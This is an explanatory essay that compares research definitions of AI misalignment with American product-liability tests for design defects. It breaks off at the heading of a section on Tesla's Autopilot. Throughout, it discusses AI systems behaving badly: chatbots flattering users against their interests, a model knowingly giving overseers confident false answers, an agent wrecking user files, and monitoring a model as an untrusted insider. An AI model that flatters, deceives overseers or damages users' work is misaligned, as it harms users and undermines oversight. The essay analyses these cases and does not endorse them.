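# Whose expectations define AI misalignment: the developer's intent or what users can reasonably expect

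## What counts as misalignment: definitions based on someone's intent

AI alignment is the branch of AI research that tries to make AI systems act as people want, and a system is misaligned when it acts otherwise. Researchers usually define what people want as someone's intent, most often that of the developer, the company that trains and releases the model, and sometimes that of the user. Courts that hear claims about dangerous products instead ask whether the product was as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect, or whether its dangers outweighed its benefits when the maker could have chosen a safer design. People who blame an AI system for an injury or a loss now bring such claims against developers, so both standards apply to the same systems and can give different results.

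Anyone judging a failure can therefore ask whether the system acted against the developer's intent, whether it acted against the user's intent, whether it was less safe than an ordinary user could reasonably expect, and whether a feasible safer design would have been worth its cost. Even in a small case, some of the answers can be yes and others no.

Under a definition based on intent, whether a chatbot is misaligned depends on whose wishes count, and on which of their wishes. Suppose a man tells a chatbot that he is about to put his savings into a restaurant, on a street where three restaurants have closed in two years, and asks what it thinks. The chatbot calls the plan brave and brilliant. The man wanted encouragement at that moment, but he also wanted to keep his savings. The developer may have published rules against flattery, and may also have trained the model on ratings from people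 who enjoyed it. An operator, which is a business that builds a service on the developer's model, may have instructed the chatbot to be supportive.

### Trying and succeeding

The best-known definition leaves open whether the intent that counts is the developer's or the user's. Paul Christiano (2018), in *Clarifying "AI Alignment"*, called an AI system A aligned with a person H when "A is trying to do what H wants it to do." Alignment in this sense describes the system's motives, not its knowledge or ability. Christiano compared the system to a human assistant who does their best for H and still gets things wrong. Such an assistant may misunderstand an instruction, fail to foresee a side effect, or foresee it and not realise that H would mind. None of these mistakes makes the assistant less aligned, and knowing everything about H would help the assistant serve H better without making them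 more aligned.

In Christiano's example, A believes that H likes apples and goes to the shop to buy some, but H prefers oranges. Christiano counts this as aligned behaviour. In terms he borrows from philosophy, A is aiming at "what H wants" under that description (the *de dicto* reading), even though the apples it aims at are not what H wants (the *de re* reading). He allowed that someone could defend a broader definition on which buying apples counts as a failure, but he liked it less because it includes many problems that he thought less urgent and likely to need quite different techniques.

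Under this definition, an aligned system also tries to find out what H wants. It has to decide whether to ask about apples and oranges, given how much the choice matters to H, how sure it already is, and how annoying the question would be. It can also get that decision wrong and still be aligned.

Under this test, the same restaurant reply could count as aligned or misaligned, depending on what the chatbot was trying to do. If it thought the man wanted encouragement above all, it was trying to do what he wanted but misjudged what that was. If training left it disposed to produce whatever wins approval, and his wishes mattered only as a means to that, it was not trying to do what he wanted.

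Christiano called his own definition "extremely imprecise", partly because it is unclear what "trying" means for a machine. He argued that we can't infer a system's motives from its training objective alone, just as we can't conclude that people are motivated to maximise their reproductive fitness because evolution selected for it. He thought "what H wants" was even more troublesome, and he considered clarifying it part of the alignment problem.

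It is also unclear who H is. Christiano's idea now goes by a narrower name, intent alignment, which he defined in a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan as the property that an AI system is trying to do what "you" want. A few sentences later he changed "you" to "we", and then, in his example of a bad outcome, to all of humanity, which wants human flourishing while the system wants paperclips. The change is harmless for a system that threatens everybody, since nobody wants a world of paperclips, but for the restaurant chatbot it leaves open the question in dispute, which is whose intent counts.

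### The developer's intent as the measure

Later writers often took H to be the people who build the system. In *Current cases of AI misalignment and their implications for future risks*, Dung (2023) stipulated that researchers will have solved the alignment problem when they know how to build AI systems that try to do what their designers want. He did not claim that designers deserve this role. He noted that a system aligned with a malicious designer might be extremely harmful, and for conceptual clarity he left the question of whose values a system ought to serve to a separate "ethical alignment problem". Even if every society agreed on the same values, he pointed out, the technical problem would remain, because systems that nobody knew how to align would still fall short of those values.

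Dung, like Christiano, distinguishes incapacity from misalignment. A crude chess program that loses to mediocre opponents is trying to win but lacks the skill. He adds that good behaviour does not prove alignment, because a powerful enough overseer can use control to make an unwilling agent behave as desired.

Dung deliberately sets a low bar for what counts as a goal. A system has a goal if attributing that goal to it helps people predict, understand or control what it does, and the goal matches the designer's if the designer is happy that the system has it. This makes the restaurant case easier to settle, at least in principle. If assuming that the chatbot seeks approval predicts its replies better than assuming that it seeks to inform, and the designer is dismayed to learn this, the chatbot is misaligned. But the case is easier because Dung disagrees with Christiano about how to identify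 goals. Dung is willing to say that the reward function fixes the goal of an agent trained by reinforcement learning (rewarding a system for desired outputs), which is close to the inference Christiano warned against.

Google DeepMind's safety researchers also measure against the developer, and they add a condition about knowledge. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, sort the ways in which AI might severely harm humanity into four areas:

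- Misuse: a user intentionally instructs the system to cause harm, against the developer's intent. A hacker who uses it to attack critical infrastructure is their example.
- Misalignment: the system "knowingly causes harm against the intent of the developer". It might give human overseers confident answers that survive scrutiny and that it knows to be incorrect.
- Mistakes: a short sequence of outputs directly causes harm, and the system did not know that it would. An agent running a power grid might overload a transmission line because it was unaware that the line needed maintenance.
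- Structural risks: harm arises from many people, organisations and AI systems acting on one another, and changing a single person's behaviour or a single system would not have prevented it.

The paper uses "knowingly" broadly. According to a footnote, the word covers a model with a learned "instinctive" bias, a model whose training led it to "honestly believe" that the developer is wrong and that some harmful act is good, and harm that the model makes no attempt to hide. A trained habit of flattery could therefore fit, even without any plan to deceive. According to the paper, the areas also overlap and leave gaps.

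One of those gaps is harm that the developer intends. A company that wants its chatbot to flatter people, and gets a chatbot that flatters people, has an aligned chatbot by both Dung's definition and DeepMind's. The resulting harm doesn't fall under DeepMind's misuse or mistakes either, since both involve harm that the developer did not intend. The gap follows from the categories' purpose. Shah and colleagues grouped dangers that need similar countermeasures, and considered only harms large enough to damage humanity as a whole. A developer does not need a research programme to stop itself from doing what it means to do. But using their definition to judge a lost restaurant investment takes it well outside the range it was made for.

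### The user's intent, and other people's

The user could also be H, and an important piece of OpenAI's early work took that view. In 2022 the company's researchers described InstructGPT, a version of the language model GPT-3 trained to follow the user's intent. They could not train the model on intent directly, so they used contractors' judgments as a substitute. The contractors wrote sample answers and ranked the model's outputs, and the researchers trained the model towards outputs that ranked well. The contractors preferred the outputs of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. The researchers acknowledged that they had matched the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly the contractors and themselves, rather than human values at large.

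InstructGPT is outdated, but its use of ratings in place of intent is still instructive. A rating records whether someone liked an answer, and the would-be restaurateur might well have given the chatbot's reply the highest rating.

What he liked and what he wanted can differ, and a developer that tells its model to serve the user has to address the difference. OpenAI now does so in its Model Spec, a published document about how its models should behave, whose current version dates from 29 October 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage in which OpenAI warns against a model that "optimizes for immediate approval" and equally against one that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". The model should consider how the user might respond to relevant information or overlooked consequences, and may raise these. It should not treat its guess about what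 the user will eventually decide as a decision already made. In the restaurant case, this presumably means mentioning the three closures and leaving the choice to him.

A system that tries its best to help a user is perfectly aligned with that user, even when the help injures a bystander. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), a Google DeepMind study by Iason Gabriel and colleagues, addresses this problem by describing alignment as a relation among four parties: the assistant, the user, the developer and society. An assistant is misaligned on this account when it disproportionately favours one party at another's expense. If it uses flattery to keep a user coming back while his savings disappear, it favours the developer over the user, whether or not the developer planned it.

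The four-party account counts a model deliberately built to flatter as misaligned, while the developer-based definitions do not. But it relies on the word "disproportionately", and even full knowledge of what the four parties want would not determine how much favour is too much. Somebody has to judge that by a standard other than intent. In this respect the account is closer to the legal tests for defective products than to Christiano's account.

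### How developers rank themselves, operators and users

AI developers have also written down whose wishes prevail. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) describes a "Chain of Command" that gives every policy and instruction a level of authority. OpenAI's hard rules come first, and neither operators (whom OpenAI calls developers) nor users can override them. Below them are defaults. Hints in the conversation can override some defaults, such as tone, but only an explicit instruction can override others, such as truthfulness and objectivity. A hard rule therefore forbids the model from helping a user with a bomb, but the model should generally mock a user who asks it to.

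The October version is newly organized around five values, starting with faithfulness to human intent. OpenAI explained in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that more capable models need judgment for situations their instructions do not explicitly address. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the order of authority is still that the company sets the boundaries, operators direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work subject to both. Mowshowitz compared the two versions and also found the hierarchy fundamentally unchanged.

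Anthropic's equivalent is the constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026. It names Anthropic, operators and users as Claude's "principals", in roughly descending order of trust. The order is not strict, because operators may restrict what Claude does for users but may not turn Claude against users' basic interests. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI's document consists of principles and rules of action, while Anthropic's emphasizes character and virtue. It is easier to tell when a model has broken a rule than when it has fallen short of a virtue, so OpenAI's document is probably better evidence of what the company intended.

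Under both documents, the developer's intent includes the user's intent. OpenAI wants its models to do what users want, within limits. A model that ignores a user's harmless request therefore goes against both OpenAI's intent and the user's, while one that refuses to help with a bomb goes against only the user's. The restaurant chatbot is harder to classify. If the man had said "just cheer me on", the praise might have been what OpenAI intended, because an explicit instruction can override the default of objectivity. But he asked what the chatbot thought, so the default still applied.

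### Why a company's intent is hard to read

A specification therefore looks like a record of intent that people can check behaviour against. OpenAI encourages this use, writing that a clear public target helps people tell "whether a behavior is a bug or ...". There are several reasons to be careful about using a specification this way.

OpenAI's Model Spec describes an aspiration. OpenAI says that it usually aims the Spec up to three months ahead of present behaviour, and that its production models do not yet fully reflect it. KIberblick's *OpenAI's Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) reported that the company repeated this warning for the October version. On OpenAI's own test scenarios, GPT-4o complied with the Spec 72% of the time, GPT-5 Thinking 89% and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking 87%. None of these is a current model, and the scenarios cover as many of the Spec's statements as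 possible with a few examples each, so the figures do not measure the share of everyday conversations that go wrong. They do show that OpenAI knew its models departed from its written intentions, and roughly how often.

A company may release a model that it knows departs from the behavior it specified. One could say the company never intended these departures, since it had specified the opposite and was working to remove them. One could also say that by measuring a failing and shipping the product anyway, the company accepted the failing as part of the product. Both descriptions are accurate, but definitions based on intent need to choose between them, because foreseeing a result is different from aiming at it. Neither Dung nor Shah and colleagues say how much foresight amounts to intent.

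Training is also evidence of the developer's intent, because the developer chooses the rewards, and these act on the model more directly than any published statement. This evidence can contradict the published document. OpenAI concedes that training can inadvertently teach behaviour inconsistent with the Spec. It treats this as "a serious bug" and adjusts either the behaviour or the Spec until they agree. It is reasonable to revise a bad rule, but if the developer can resolve a mismatch by rewriting its stated intent, then whether a behaviour counts as misaligned depends as much on the document's date as on its content.

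The dates are close together. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026), a collection of the company's own notices, lists revisions on 18 August and 29 October 2026. In OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the version of the previous October, the first general principle was maximising helpfulness and freedom for users. Mowshowitz judges the latest version to be much like its predecessor overall, but he records one change that could matter in a dispute: OpenAI moved the rule on controlling side effects from the highest level of authority to one that users can override. An agent that wrecked a user's files in September broke a rule which no user could waive. In November the same act broke a waivable one. (Mowshowitz also reports an AI model's opinion that the change makes no practical difference.)

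The Spec also doesn't cover everything a user encounters. OpenAI says it describes the model and "not the entire product", which also includes memory, monitoring and other layers. On the day it published the October Spec, OpenAI announced a change to make GPT-6 in ChatGPT more concise and less flattering. The change applied to people on the free and cheapest plans and those not signed in. On the more expensive plans, it applied only to the fallback model that takes over when a customer reaches the message limit. OpenAI gave no reason in the notice, though the main model on those plans may already have been less flattering. Whatever the reason, the same published intention about flattery was compatible with different products for different customers.

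It is also unclear whose intent counts as the company's. Dozens of people at OpenAI have written text for the Spec, with input from research, product, legal, policy and communications staff. Its goals include empowering users, preventing serious harm and keeping what OpenAI calls its "license to operate". OpenAI also commits to training for the user's benefit, and not for revenue or for time on the site that doesn't benefit the user, but outsiders cannot confirm from the document that the people who choose the training rewards honour that commitment. A company can also advertise a trusted adviser to buyers while its specification lists the ways the model still falls short. Lawyers have proposed avoiding some of these problems by asking only what a manufacturer evidently meant its product to do, its "manifest intent", but applying this test to AI raises other problems.

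### Bug, mistake or misalignment

Even when it is settled whose intent counts and what that person intended, people disagree about whether every unwanted behaviour is misalignment. An assistant that books a meeting an hour late because it mishandled a time zone has done something nobody intended, and most programmers would call it a bug. Christiano and Dung would say the assistant lacked ability. Shah and colleagues would say it made a mistake, though their paper is about far larger ones.

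The reason to keep misalignment and mistakes separate is that they call for different remedies. Shah and colleagues argue that when no adversary is present, ordinary safety engineering such as testing can greatly reduce the danger, and that it should work on AI mistakes about as well as it has on human ones. They do not express the same confidence about misalignment. For a system that may be working against its developer, they propose a second line of defence borrowed from computer security, which treats the model as an untrusted insider and relies on monitoring and restricted access. If one word covers both problems, an engineer cannot tell from it which defence to use. Mowshowitz makes a related complaint that the new Model Spec merges "misaligned goals" and "execution errors", which the old version listed as separate sources of risk, into "failures originating with GPT". He would like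 the distinction back.

However, the distinction between misalignment and a bug depends on the system's internal workings, which behaviour alone rarely reveals. The boundary is also less firm than the apples example suggests. A system that is slightly wrong about what a person wants has made an error, but as its picture of that person becomes less accurate, it becomes hard to say how it differs from a system with a different goal. Many failures that look like misalignment and many that look like bugs also come from the same source, training that rewarded something slightly different from what the developer intended. Dung accordingly counts the confident falsehoods of chatbots such as ChatGPT as present-day cases of misalignment, where others would see a lack of knowledge. OpenAI's "serious bug" was behaviour that training taught against the company's wishes, which may be a very clear case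 of misalignment on Dung's definition. If developers decide which word applies, they have an obvious reason to prefer "bug".

The argument from remedies seems right for the people who have to fix the problem, but it is less useful to anyone outside the company. An investigator could start with the transcript to learn whether the restaurant chatbot gave the man dangerous advice. Finding out whether it misjudged him or was seeking his approval would require the training records and probably experiments on the model itself.

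## How courts decide that a product's design is defective

In product liability cases, where people claim damages for injuries from defective products, American courts look for defects in the product, not bad motives in its maker. Product liability law therefore mostly avoids the question of what a chatbot was trying to do. In *Barker v. Lull Engineering Co* (1978), a case about a lifting machine, the Supreme Court of California wrote that a jury must "focus on the product, not on the manufacturer's conduct". There is a separate dispute about whether a chatbot counts as a product.

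### Three kinds of defect

A unit has a manufacturing defect when it departs from its intended design, as with the one soda bottle in ten thousand that explodes. A design defect is a danger in the plans, so every unit has it. The example in *Barker* is an earth-moving machine sold without rear-view mirrors. A warning defect is a missing or inadequate warning or instruction, such as poor directions for assembling a telescope's sun filter.

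Courts measure only manufacturing defects against the maker's own design. If a bottle explodes, they can compare it with its blueprint or with other bottles of the same design. That comparison is useless for a machine designed without mirrors, because the machine matches both its plans and every other machine off the line. The Supreme Court of California worried that jurors told only to look for a "defective design" might conclude that a product built as intended could never be defective.

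Texas courts are strict about comparing a product with its manufacturer's specifications or planned output. In *Ford v. Ledesma* (2007), which CALI's *Product Liability Based on Dangerous or Defective Condition* reprints, the rear axle assembly of a new pickup truck had come apart. The driver said this made him hit two parked cars, while Ford said the collision broke the assembly. Jurors awarded the driver $215,380 after the trial judge asked them whether the truck was more dangerous than an ordinary user would expect. The Supreme Court of Texas ordered a new trial because nobody had asked the jurors whether the truck deviated from Ford's specifications or planned output.

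This rule is the closest product law comes to defining misalignment by the developer's intent. If a developer specified an honest chatbot and got a flattering one, someone could call the result a departure from the intended design. But everyone who uses a given model gets the same trained network, so there is no defective copy to compare with good ones. It is also unclear whether a published specification counts as the design when the developer knows the model falls short of it. For both reasons, arguments about chatbots tend to become arguments about design defects, where the maker's plans are themselves in dispute.

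### Section 402A and the ordinary consumer

For most of the nineteenth century, an injured person could generally sue only someone they had a contract with, usually the shop. New York's highest court largely abandoned that restriction in 1916, in a case about a Buick with a bad wheel (Rothstein and Coleman, 2022, *Differentiating Strict Products Liability's Cost-Benefit Analysis from Negligence*). The injured person still had to prove negligence, meaning that the maker had failed to take reasonable care, and the maker held most of the evidence. In 1963 California's highest court removed the need to prove negligence and made manufacturers liable for defective products however careful they had been, a rule called strict liability.

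Two years later the American Law Institute, a private body of lawyers, judges and scholars, endorsed strict liability in section 402A of its *Restatement (Second) of Torts*. The institute's Restatements summarise the law and do not bind courts, but judges follow them. Almost every state adopted section 402A within a few years, according to Clune's *The Contemporary Case for Consumer Expectations*.

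The text, available in InDret's *Defectiveness distinguished from dangerousness*, makes a seller liable for physical harm from a product "in a defective condition unreasonably dangerous to the user or consumer". The seller is liable even if it took all possible care and had no contract with the injured person. Liability covers only physical harm to people or their property, which matters for AI. The man whose chatbot praised his restaurant plan lost only money, and the economic loss rule generally bars tort damages for purely financial loss.

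In comment i, one of the notes attached to the section, the drafters explained what "unreasonably dangerous" means. To qualify, a product must be more dangerous than the ordinary consumer who buys it would expect, given what the community commonly knows about such products. Good whiskey is not unreasonably dangerous just because it makes people drunk and is especially dangerous to alcoholics, but whiskey containing a dangerous amount of fusel oil is. Butter does not qualify even if it leads to heart attacks, unless it is contaminated with poisonous fish oil. Good tobacco does not qualify either, although smoking may be harmful.

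This is the original consumer expectations test. It is appealing because everybody knows what good butter is like and can therefore recognise bad butter. But the drafters never asked whether somebody could have designed safer butter or a safer cigarette, which is a weakness of the test.

### *Barker* and the second test

Ray Barker was standing in for the regular operator of a high-lift loader on sloping ground at a building site in Santa Cruz. As he lifted a load of lumber, his co-workers thought the loader was tipping and shouted at him to jump. He did, and a falling piece of lumber hit him. His experts said the loader should have had outriggers (arms that brace a machine against the ground), a roll bar, seat belts and a "park" position. The maker's experts replied that seat belts would have slowed an operator's escape, that outriggers would have turned the loader into a crane, and that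 Barker had used it on unsuitable terrain.

The jury found for the maker by ten votes to two. The trial judge had told the jurors to decide whether the loader was "unreasonably dangerous for its intended use", and the state's highest court reversed the verdict because of that phrase. Jurors could read it in the sense used in comment i, which would protect the maker of any product no more dangerous than people expected. The judges would not let "the low esteem in which the public might hold a dangerous product" reduce its maker's responsibility. They cited *Luque v. McLean* (1972), in which the Supreme Court of California had held that a power mower with an unguarded hole could be defective even though any buyer could see the hole.

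The court then set out two tests, and a design that fails either one is defective. Under the consumer expectations test, the injured person must show that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when used in an intended or reasonably foreseeable way. Under the risk-utility test, which California judges call risk-benefit, a design is defective unless its benefits outweigh its dangers. Jurors may consider how serious and how likely the danger was, whether a safer design was mechanically feasible, what it would have cost, and how the change would have affected the product and its users.

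The two tests place the burden of proof differently. Under the risk-utility test, the injured person only has to show that the design caused the injury. The maker must then persuade the jury that the design's benefits outweighed its dangers. The Supreme Court of California reasoned that the feasibility and cost of other designs are technical matters that the maker knows best. It also let jurors judge the design using what is known by the time of trial, so a maker who took every reasonable precaution can still lose if they find the design unsafe for "consumers, users, or bystanders". A bystander may have had no expectations of the product at all, but can still rely on the weighing of risks and benefits.

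### *Soule* and the limits of everyday experience

After *Barker*, California courts disagreed about how far jurors could rely on expectations in technical cases. The Supreme Court of California settled the question in *Soule v. General Motors Corp* (1994). Terri Soule was driving a Camaro when another car skidded into it near the left front wheel. The wheel broke loose, collapsed backwards and crushed the floor under her feet. She fractured both ankles. Experts argued about welds, brackets and collision forces. The trial judge let the jurors use either of the *Barker* tests, and they awarded her $1.65 million.

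The court held that this was a mistake, because the expectations test applies only when jurors can conclude from users' everyday experience that a product's design fell below minimum assumptions about safety. Car owners expect that a car will not explode while idling at a stoplight, lose its brakes on leaving the dealership, or catch fire in a two-mile-an-hour collision. If someone proves that the design caused such a failure, the maker may not respond with expert testimony on the design's merits. But nobody knows from everyday experience how a wheel bracket should behave in an angled collision at a disputed speed, so in such cases jurors have to weigh risks and benefits. Soule kept her award only because the trial had focused on expert evidence throughout, and the judges thought it unlikely that the wrong instruction had affected the verdict.

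A recent case against Tesla shows that the line is still hard to draw. In December 2018 Mallory Harcourt left the key fob in her four-day-old Model X with the doors open. Her two-year-old son climbed in, pressed the brake, shifted into drive and pressed the accelerator, and the car pinned her against a wall. The car had no start button, which she had assumed would be an obstacle to a small child. It had an optional PIN code, but she didn't know about it. When she sued, she relied on the expectations test alone and formally gave up the risk-utility test. The trial judge told her that she "may be right" about the car being defective but dismissed the case.

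In *Harcourt v. Tesla, Inc* (2026), the California Court of Appeal upheld the dismissal. The judges reasoned that almost every injury is a surprise, so if surprise were enough, every product that hurt someone would be defective. They identified two situations where the state's highest court had recognised minimum assumptions about safety. One is a common safety device in a common circumstance, such as a grab bar within reach of a bus seat. The other is extreme failure, like the exploding car. Lower courts have gone somewhat further, allowing the test for airbags and asbestos products but not for rare drug side effects or car roofs that collapse in a rollover.

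Chatbots are hard to place on this list. Jurors might think a chatbot that encourages a suicidal user has failed as plainly as a car that explodes at a stoplight. But a judge might decide that the public has no settled assumptions about what such software does in a long and unusual conversation, and that the case is more like the one involving the toddler in the Tesla. A person suing in California would therefore be unwise to take the same risk Harcourt did.

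### The Third Restatement

The American Law Institute changed its position in 1997, when it approved the products volume of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*. Under section 2(b), a design is defective when a reasonable alternative design would have reduced or avoided the product's foreseeable risks, and omitting it makes the product "not reasonably safe". A reasonable alternative design is one that is safer, feasible and affordable. The injured person normally has to show that one existed, whereas California puts the burden on the manufacturer. Consumers' expectations remain relevant when courts weigh the design, but according to FindLaw's *U.S. Product Liability Law Undergoes Revisions* they are no longer an independent standard.

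The drafters also discouraged courts from condemning whole categories of products. Alcohol, firearms and above-ground swimming pools pose substantial risks, but where no one could show a manufacturing defect, a poor warning or a better design, the drafters left legislatures and agencies to decide whether such products should be sold. A developer could argue that courts should treat companion chatbots the same way. Someone hurt by one would then have to propose a safer design, because arguing that companion chatbots should not be sold at all would probably fail.

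Section 3 of *Restatement Third, Torts* (Henderson, Patterson and colleagues, 1997) covers accidents in which nobody can find the flaw, perhaps because the accident destroyed it. Jurors may infer a defect, without identifying it, if the incident was of a kind that ordinarily results from a defect and other causes do not fully account for it. Lawyers call this the malfunction doctrine. Not all courts follow it. In *Ledesma*, the Texas judges said that a failure alone is generally not enough and that someone must identify the specific defect.

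According to The ALI Adviser's *Recovering Strict Products Liability for the Age of AI*, an essay on the institute's website, the drafters returned to the manufacturer's intent to define a malfunction. They counted only manifest intent, which is what the manufacturer evidently meant the product to do, and not its memos or private hopes. For example, a carmaker plainly intends an airbag to inflate when certain physical triggers occur. If the airbag follows those triggers and a passenger still gets hurt, it has not malfunctioned, and the passenger has to argue that the design was defective instead.

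This definition works well for an airbag, which has a single function. The essay argues that it works much less well for AI models, and later proposals for an AI malfunction rule start from that criticism.

### How the states divide

Clune surveyed the tests in all fifty states and Washington, D.C. in 2024. The totals below are approximate because her categories are finer than the ones used here and some states have switched tests more than once.

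| Approach to design defects | Jurisdictions | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer expectations, in the original or a modified form | 15 | Nevada, Kansas, Indiana, Oregon |
| Risk-utility, or something very close to it | 21 | Texas, Georgia, Michigan, Ohio |
| Both tests open to the injured person | 7 | Pennsylvania, Washington, New York |
| Expectations only in cases simple enough for everyday experience | 4 | California, Arizona, Colorado, Florida |
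| Other arrangements | 4 | Illinois, Maryland, Missouri, New Jersey |

Sharkey (2024), in *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, agrees that most courts now use some form of risk-utility test, but adds that the demanding alternative-design rule has not spread widely. This seems to conflict with Clune's count of at least 22 jurisdictions that require proof of an alternative design, including five that give juries an expectations instruction. Sharkey may mean the Third Restatement's rule as a whole, which Pennsylvania's highest court, for example, expressly declined to adopt.

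The outcome of a case can depend on the state. In *Ford v. Trejo* (2017), which appears in CALI's *Design Defects (Socratic Script)*, a man died when the roof of his Ford Excursion failed in a rollover, and a Nevada jury awarded $4.5 million under the expectations test. Ford objected that consumers have no expectations about the ratio of a roof's strength to a vehicle's weight. Nevada's Supreme Court answered that experts could explain the risks and jurors could then judge whether the roof gave less protection than a reasonable consumer would expect. California does not apply the expectations test to roofs in rollovers. The European Union has written an expectations standard into statute.

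### A hypothetical: the price of a crisis safeguard

An example with invented figures shows how the risk-utility test works. Suppose a developer could add a crisis safeguard to its chatbot that would end any conversation that seems to be about self-harm and show a helpline number. The safeguard would cost $20 million a year, made up of $6 million for staff and computing and $14 million in lost value from useful conversations that it would wrongly cut off, such as a novelist's or a nurse's. Each injury counts as a loss of $5 million.

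If the safeguard would prevent 12 injuries a year, it would avoid a loss of 12 × $5 million = $60 million at a cost of $20 million. The design without it is defective, because leaving it out saves $20 million but costs other people three times as much. If the safeguard would prevent only 3 injuries a year, the avoided loss is $15 million, which is less than the cost, so the design without it is not defective. The break-even point is 4 injuries a year.

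In a real trial nobody would know the number. Suppose the injured person's expert says 12, the developer's expert says 3, and the jurors think the true number is as likely to be above 4 as below it. With the same evidence and the same safeguard, the developer loses in California, because it had to persuade the jurors that the benefits of its design outweighed the dangers. It wins in Texas, because the injured person had to prove that a safer alternative existed.

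The safeguard might also hurt people. The judges in *Barker* discussed an older Californian case about the position of a car's fuel tank. One issue in that case was whether moving the tank would have prevented the explosion but caused more injuries in more common kinds of accident. If ending conversations abruptly prevents 12 injuries but causes 9 others, among people the chatbot had been keeping calm, the safeguard prevents a net 3 injuries and the developer was right to leave it out.

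A design that compares well with one alternative can still be defective. An injured person who loses the argument over the $20 million safeguard could propose a milder one that shows the helpline number and lets the conversation continue. If that safeguard costs $4 million and prevents 2 injuries, it avoids $10 million in harm, and a design without it is defective.

Clune notes that courts also differ in what they compare. Some have weighed a product's total benefits against its total risks, while others have weighed only the costs and benefits of adding one safety feature. If the chatbot is worth $2 billion a year to its users, it will pass the first test with or without the safeguard, as will almost any popular product. Only the second test shows whether the design should have included the safeguard.

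The arithmetic makes the test look more exact than it is. Judges give jurors a list of considerations without weights, and no statute assigns a value to a nurse's interrupted conversation. The figures, such as whether the safeguard would save 12 people or 3, also have no direct role in the expectations test. Jurors applying that test would ask whether an ordinary user expects a chatbot to carry on as normal with someone who has just described a plan to kill themselves.

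### Products that pass one test and fail the other

A design with an obvious danger can pass the consumer-expectations test and still fail the risk-utility test. Rothstein and Coleman illustrate risk-utility with a lawnmower that has no safety guard, where jurors weigh the risk of injury against a lower price, lighter weight and easier handling. A buyer can see that the guard is missing, so the mower meets the buyer's expectations. But if a guard would cost a few dollars and prevent many injuries, the design is still defective. A chatbot with a warning on every page that it may give dangerous medical advice is in a similar position if the developer could have inexpensively stopped it from giving that advice.

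A product can pass the risk-utility test and still fail the expectations test if its maker oversold it. New York recognises two claims, one for breach of an implied warranty, which depends on expectations, and one for strict liability, which is judged by risk-utility. The leading case, *Denny v. Ford* (1995), was about a Bronco II that rolled over when its driver braked hard to avoid a deer. The jury found that the vehicle was not defective under risk-utility but that Ford had breached its warranty. The state's highest court held that the two findings were consistent, because a high, narrow vehicle might be useful enough off-road to justify its dangers and still fall short of what buyers expect from one marketed for suburban driving.

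The two tests can also give different results for the crisis safeguard that would prevent 3 injuries. Under risk-utility, the developer may be justified in leaving it out. But if its advertisements promise a companion that always notices when a user is in trouble, the chatbot will not meet the expectations they create. The developer could fix this by changing the advertisements, but that would not change the risk-utility result.

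So neither test always favours the injured person. According to H2O's legal casebook *Products Liability*, each side argues for whichever test suits its facts, so the two sides switch positions from case to case.

### Objections and replies

Manufacturers mainly complain that the expectations test is vague. In *Soule*, General Motors called it an "unworkable, amorphic, fleeting standard" and argued that consumers' opinions are unstable and often unreasonable, and that consumers don't know how safe a complex product can be. Some judges agree. In *Izzarelli v. R.J. Reynolds Tobacco Company*, Justice Zarella (2016) wanted Connecticut to replace its tests with the Third Restatement's.

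The California Supreme Court replied that people do have some legitimate expectations about safety, and that its limits on the test dealt with most of the company's concerns. People can judge some failures without prior experience of the product. An earlier California decision involved a dockboard, a spring-loaded bridge between a loading dock and a truck, that suddenly flew apart. The judges imagined that a juror who had never seen a dockboard would think, "Whatever the user may have expected from that contraption, it certainly wasn't that." Clune adds that states that kept the test have made it more specific, and that some now allow evidence of risks and benefits as part of it.

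This reply is convincing for disasters but less so for other cases. When a product is new, people may have no expectations of it, or may have taken them from advertising and films. Surveys could provide some evidence of what people expect, but a court would still have to decide which expectations are reasonable.

Critics object that the risk-utility test is expensive and unfair to one side or the other. Injured people need engineers to design the safer product that the manufacturer didn't build. Nebraska's Supreme Court refused to require proof of an alternative design for this reason, saying that it would restore the burden that strict liability was supposed to remove. Manufacturers object that jurors judge in hindsight, when a danger that nobody noticed in time looks obvious. Jurors also meet one badly injured person and none of the customers who liked the product as it was.

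California addresses the problem of cost by shifting the burden of proof to the manufacturer. General Motors objected that this made it prove a negative, but the court replied in *Soule* that a manufacturer need only show that its design's benefits outweighed its dangers, not that the design was the safest possible. Under the Third Restatement, hindsight matters less because only foreseeable risks count. Rothstein and Coleman reject the broader criticism that weighing costs and benefits is just negligence under another name, and propose five standards that keep the weighing but are stricter than negligence.

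The expectations test may also save injured people less money than its supporters hope. Clune cites a survey which found that in states using only that test, plaintiffs almost always offered evidence of an alternative design, even though the test didn't require it. Jurors apparently find it easier to believe that a product should have been safer once someone has shown them how. With AI, shifting the burden of proof to the developer may matter more than the choice of test, because the developer holds the conversation logs, its own test results and the designs it rejected.

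### Four questions for each incident

Intent and the two legal tests together give four questions to put to every incident, and each calls for its own evidence.

1. Did the system act against the developer's intent? The evidence includes the specification, the training rewards, and what the company did once it knew about the behaviour.
2. Did the system act against the user's intent? The user's instructions come first, but the purpose behind them counts too when it is evident from the conversation.
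3. Was the system less safe than an ordinary user could reasonably expect? Advertising, warnings and common experience all bear on this. The question is worth asking even where a Californian judge would keep it from the jury, though the honest answer may be that users had no settled expectation.
4. Would a feasible safer design have been worth its cost? The cost includes whatever the change would take away from other users, and outside a courtroom neither side has to carry the burden of proof.

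A "yes" to any of these questions means that the system failed by that standard. For anyone to win a lawsuit, a court would also have to find that the system was a product, that it caused the harm, and that the law compensates that kind of harm. When a bystander is hurt, the user may have got exactly what they asked for and expected. In that case, the fourth question is often the only one of the last three under which the bystander's injury counts.

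## Tesla's Autopilot: a jury verdict on a driving system

In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami held Tesla partly liable for a death involving Autopilot, a set of features that keep a car in its lane and control its speed. WSHB, a law firm writing from the defence side, calls it the first American verdict to hold Tesla liable for a death tied directly to Autopilot's operation. The driver had admitted reaching for his phone.

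### The crash on Card Sound Road

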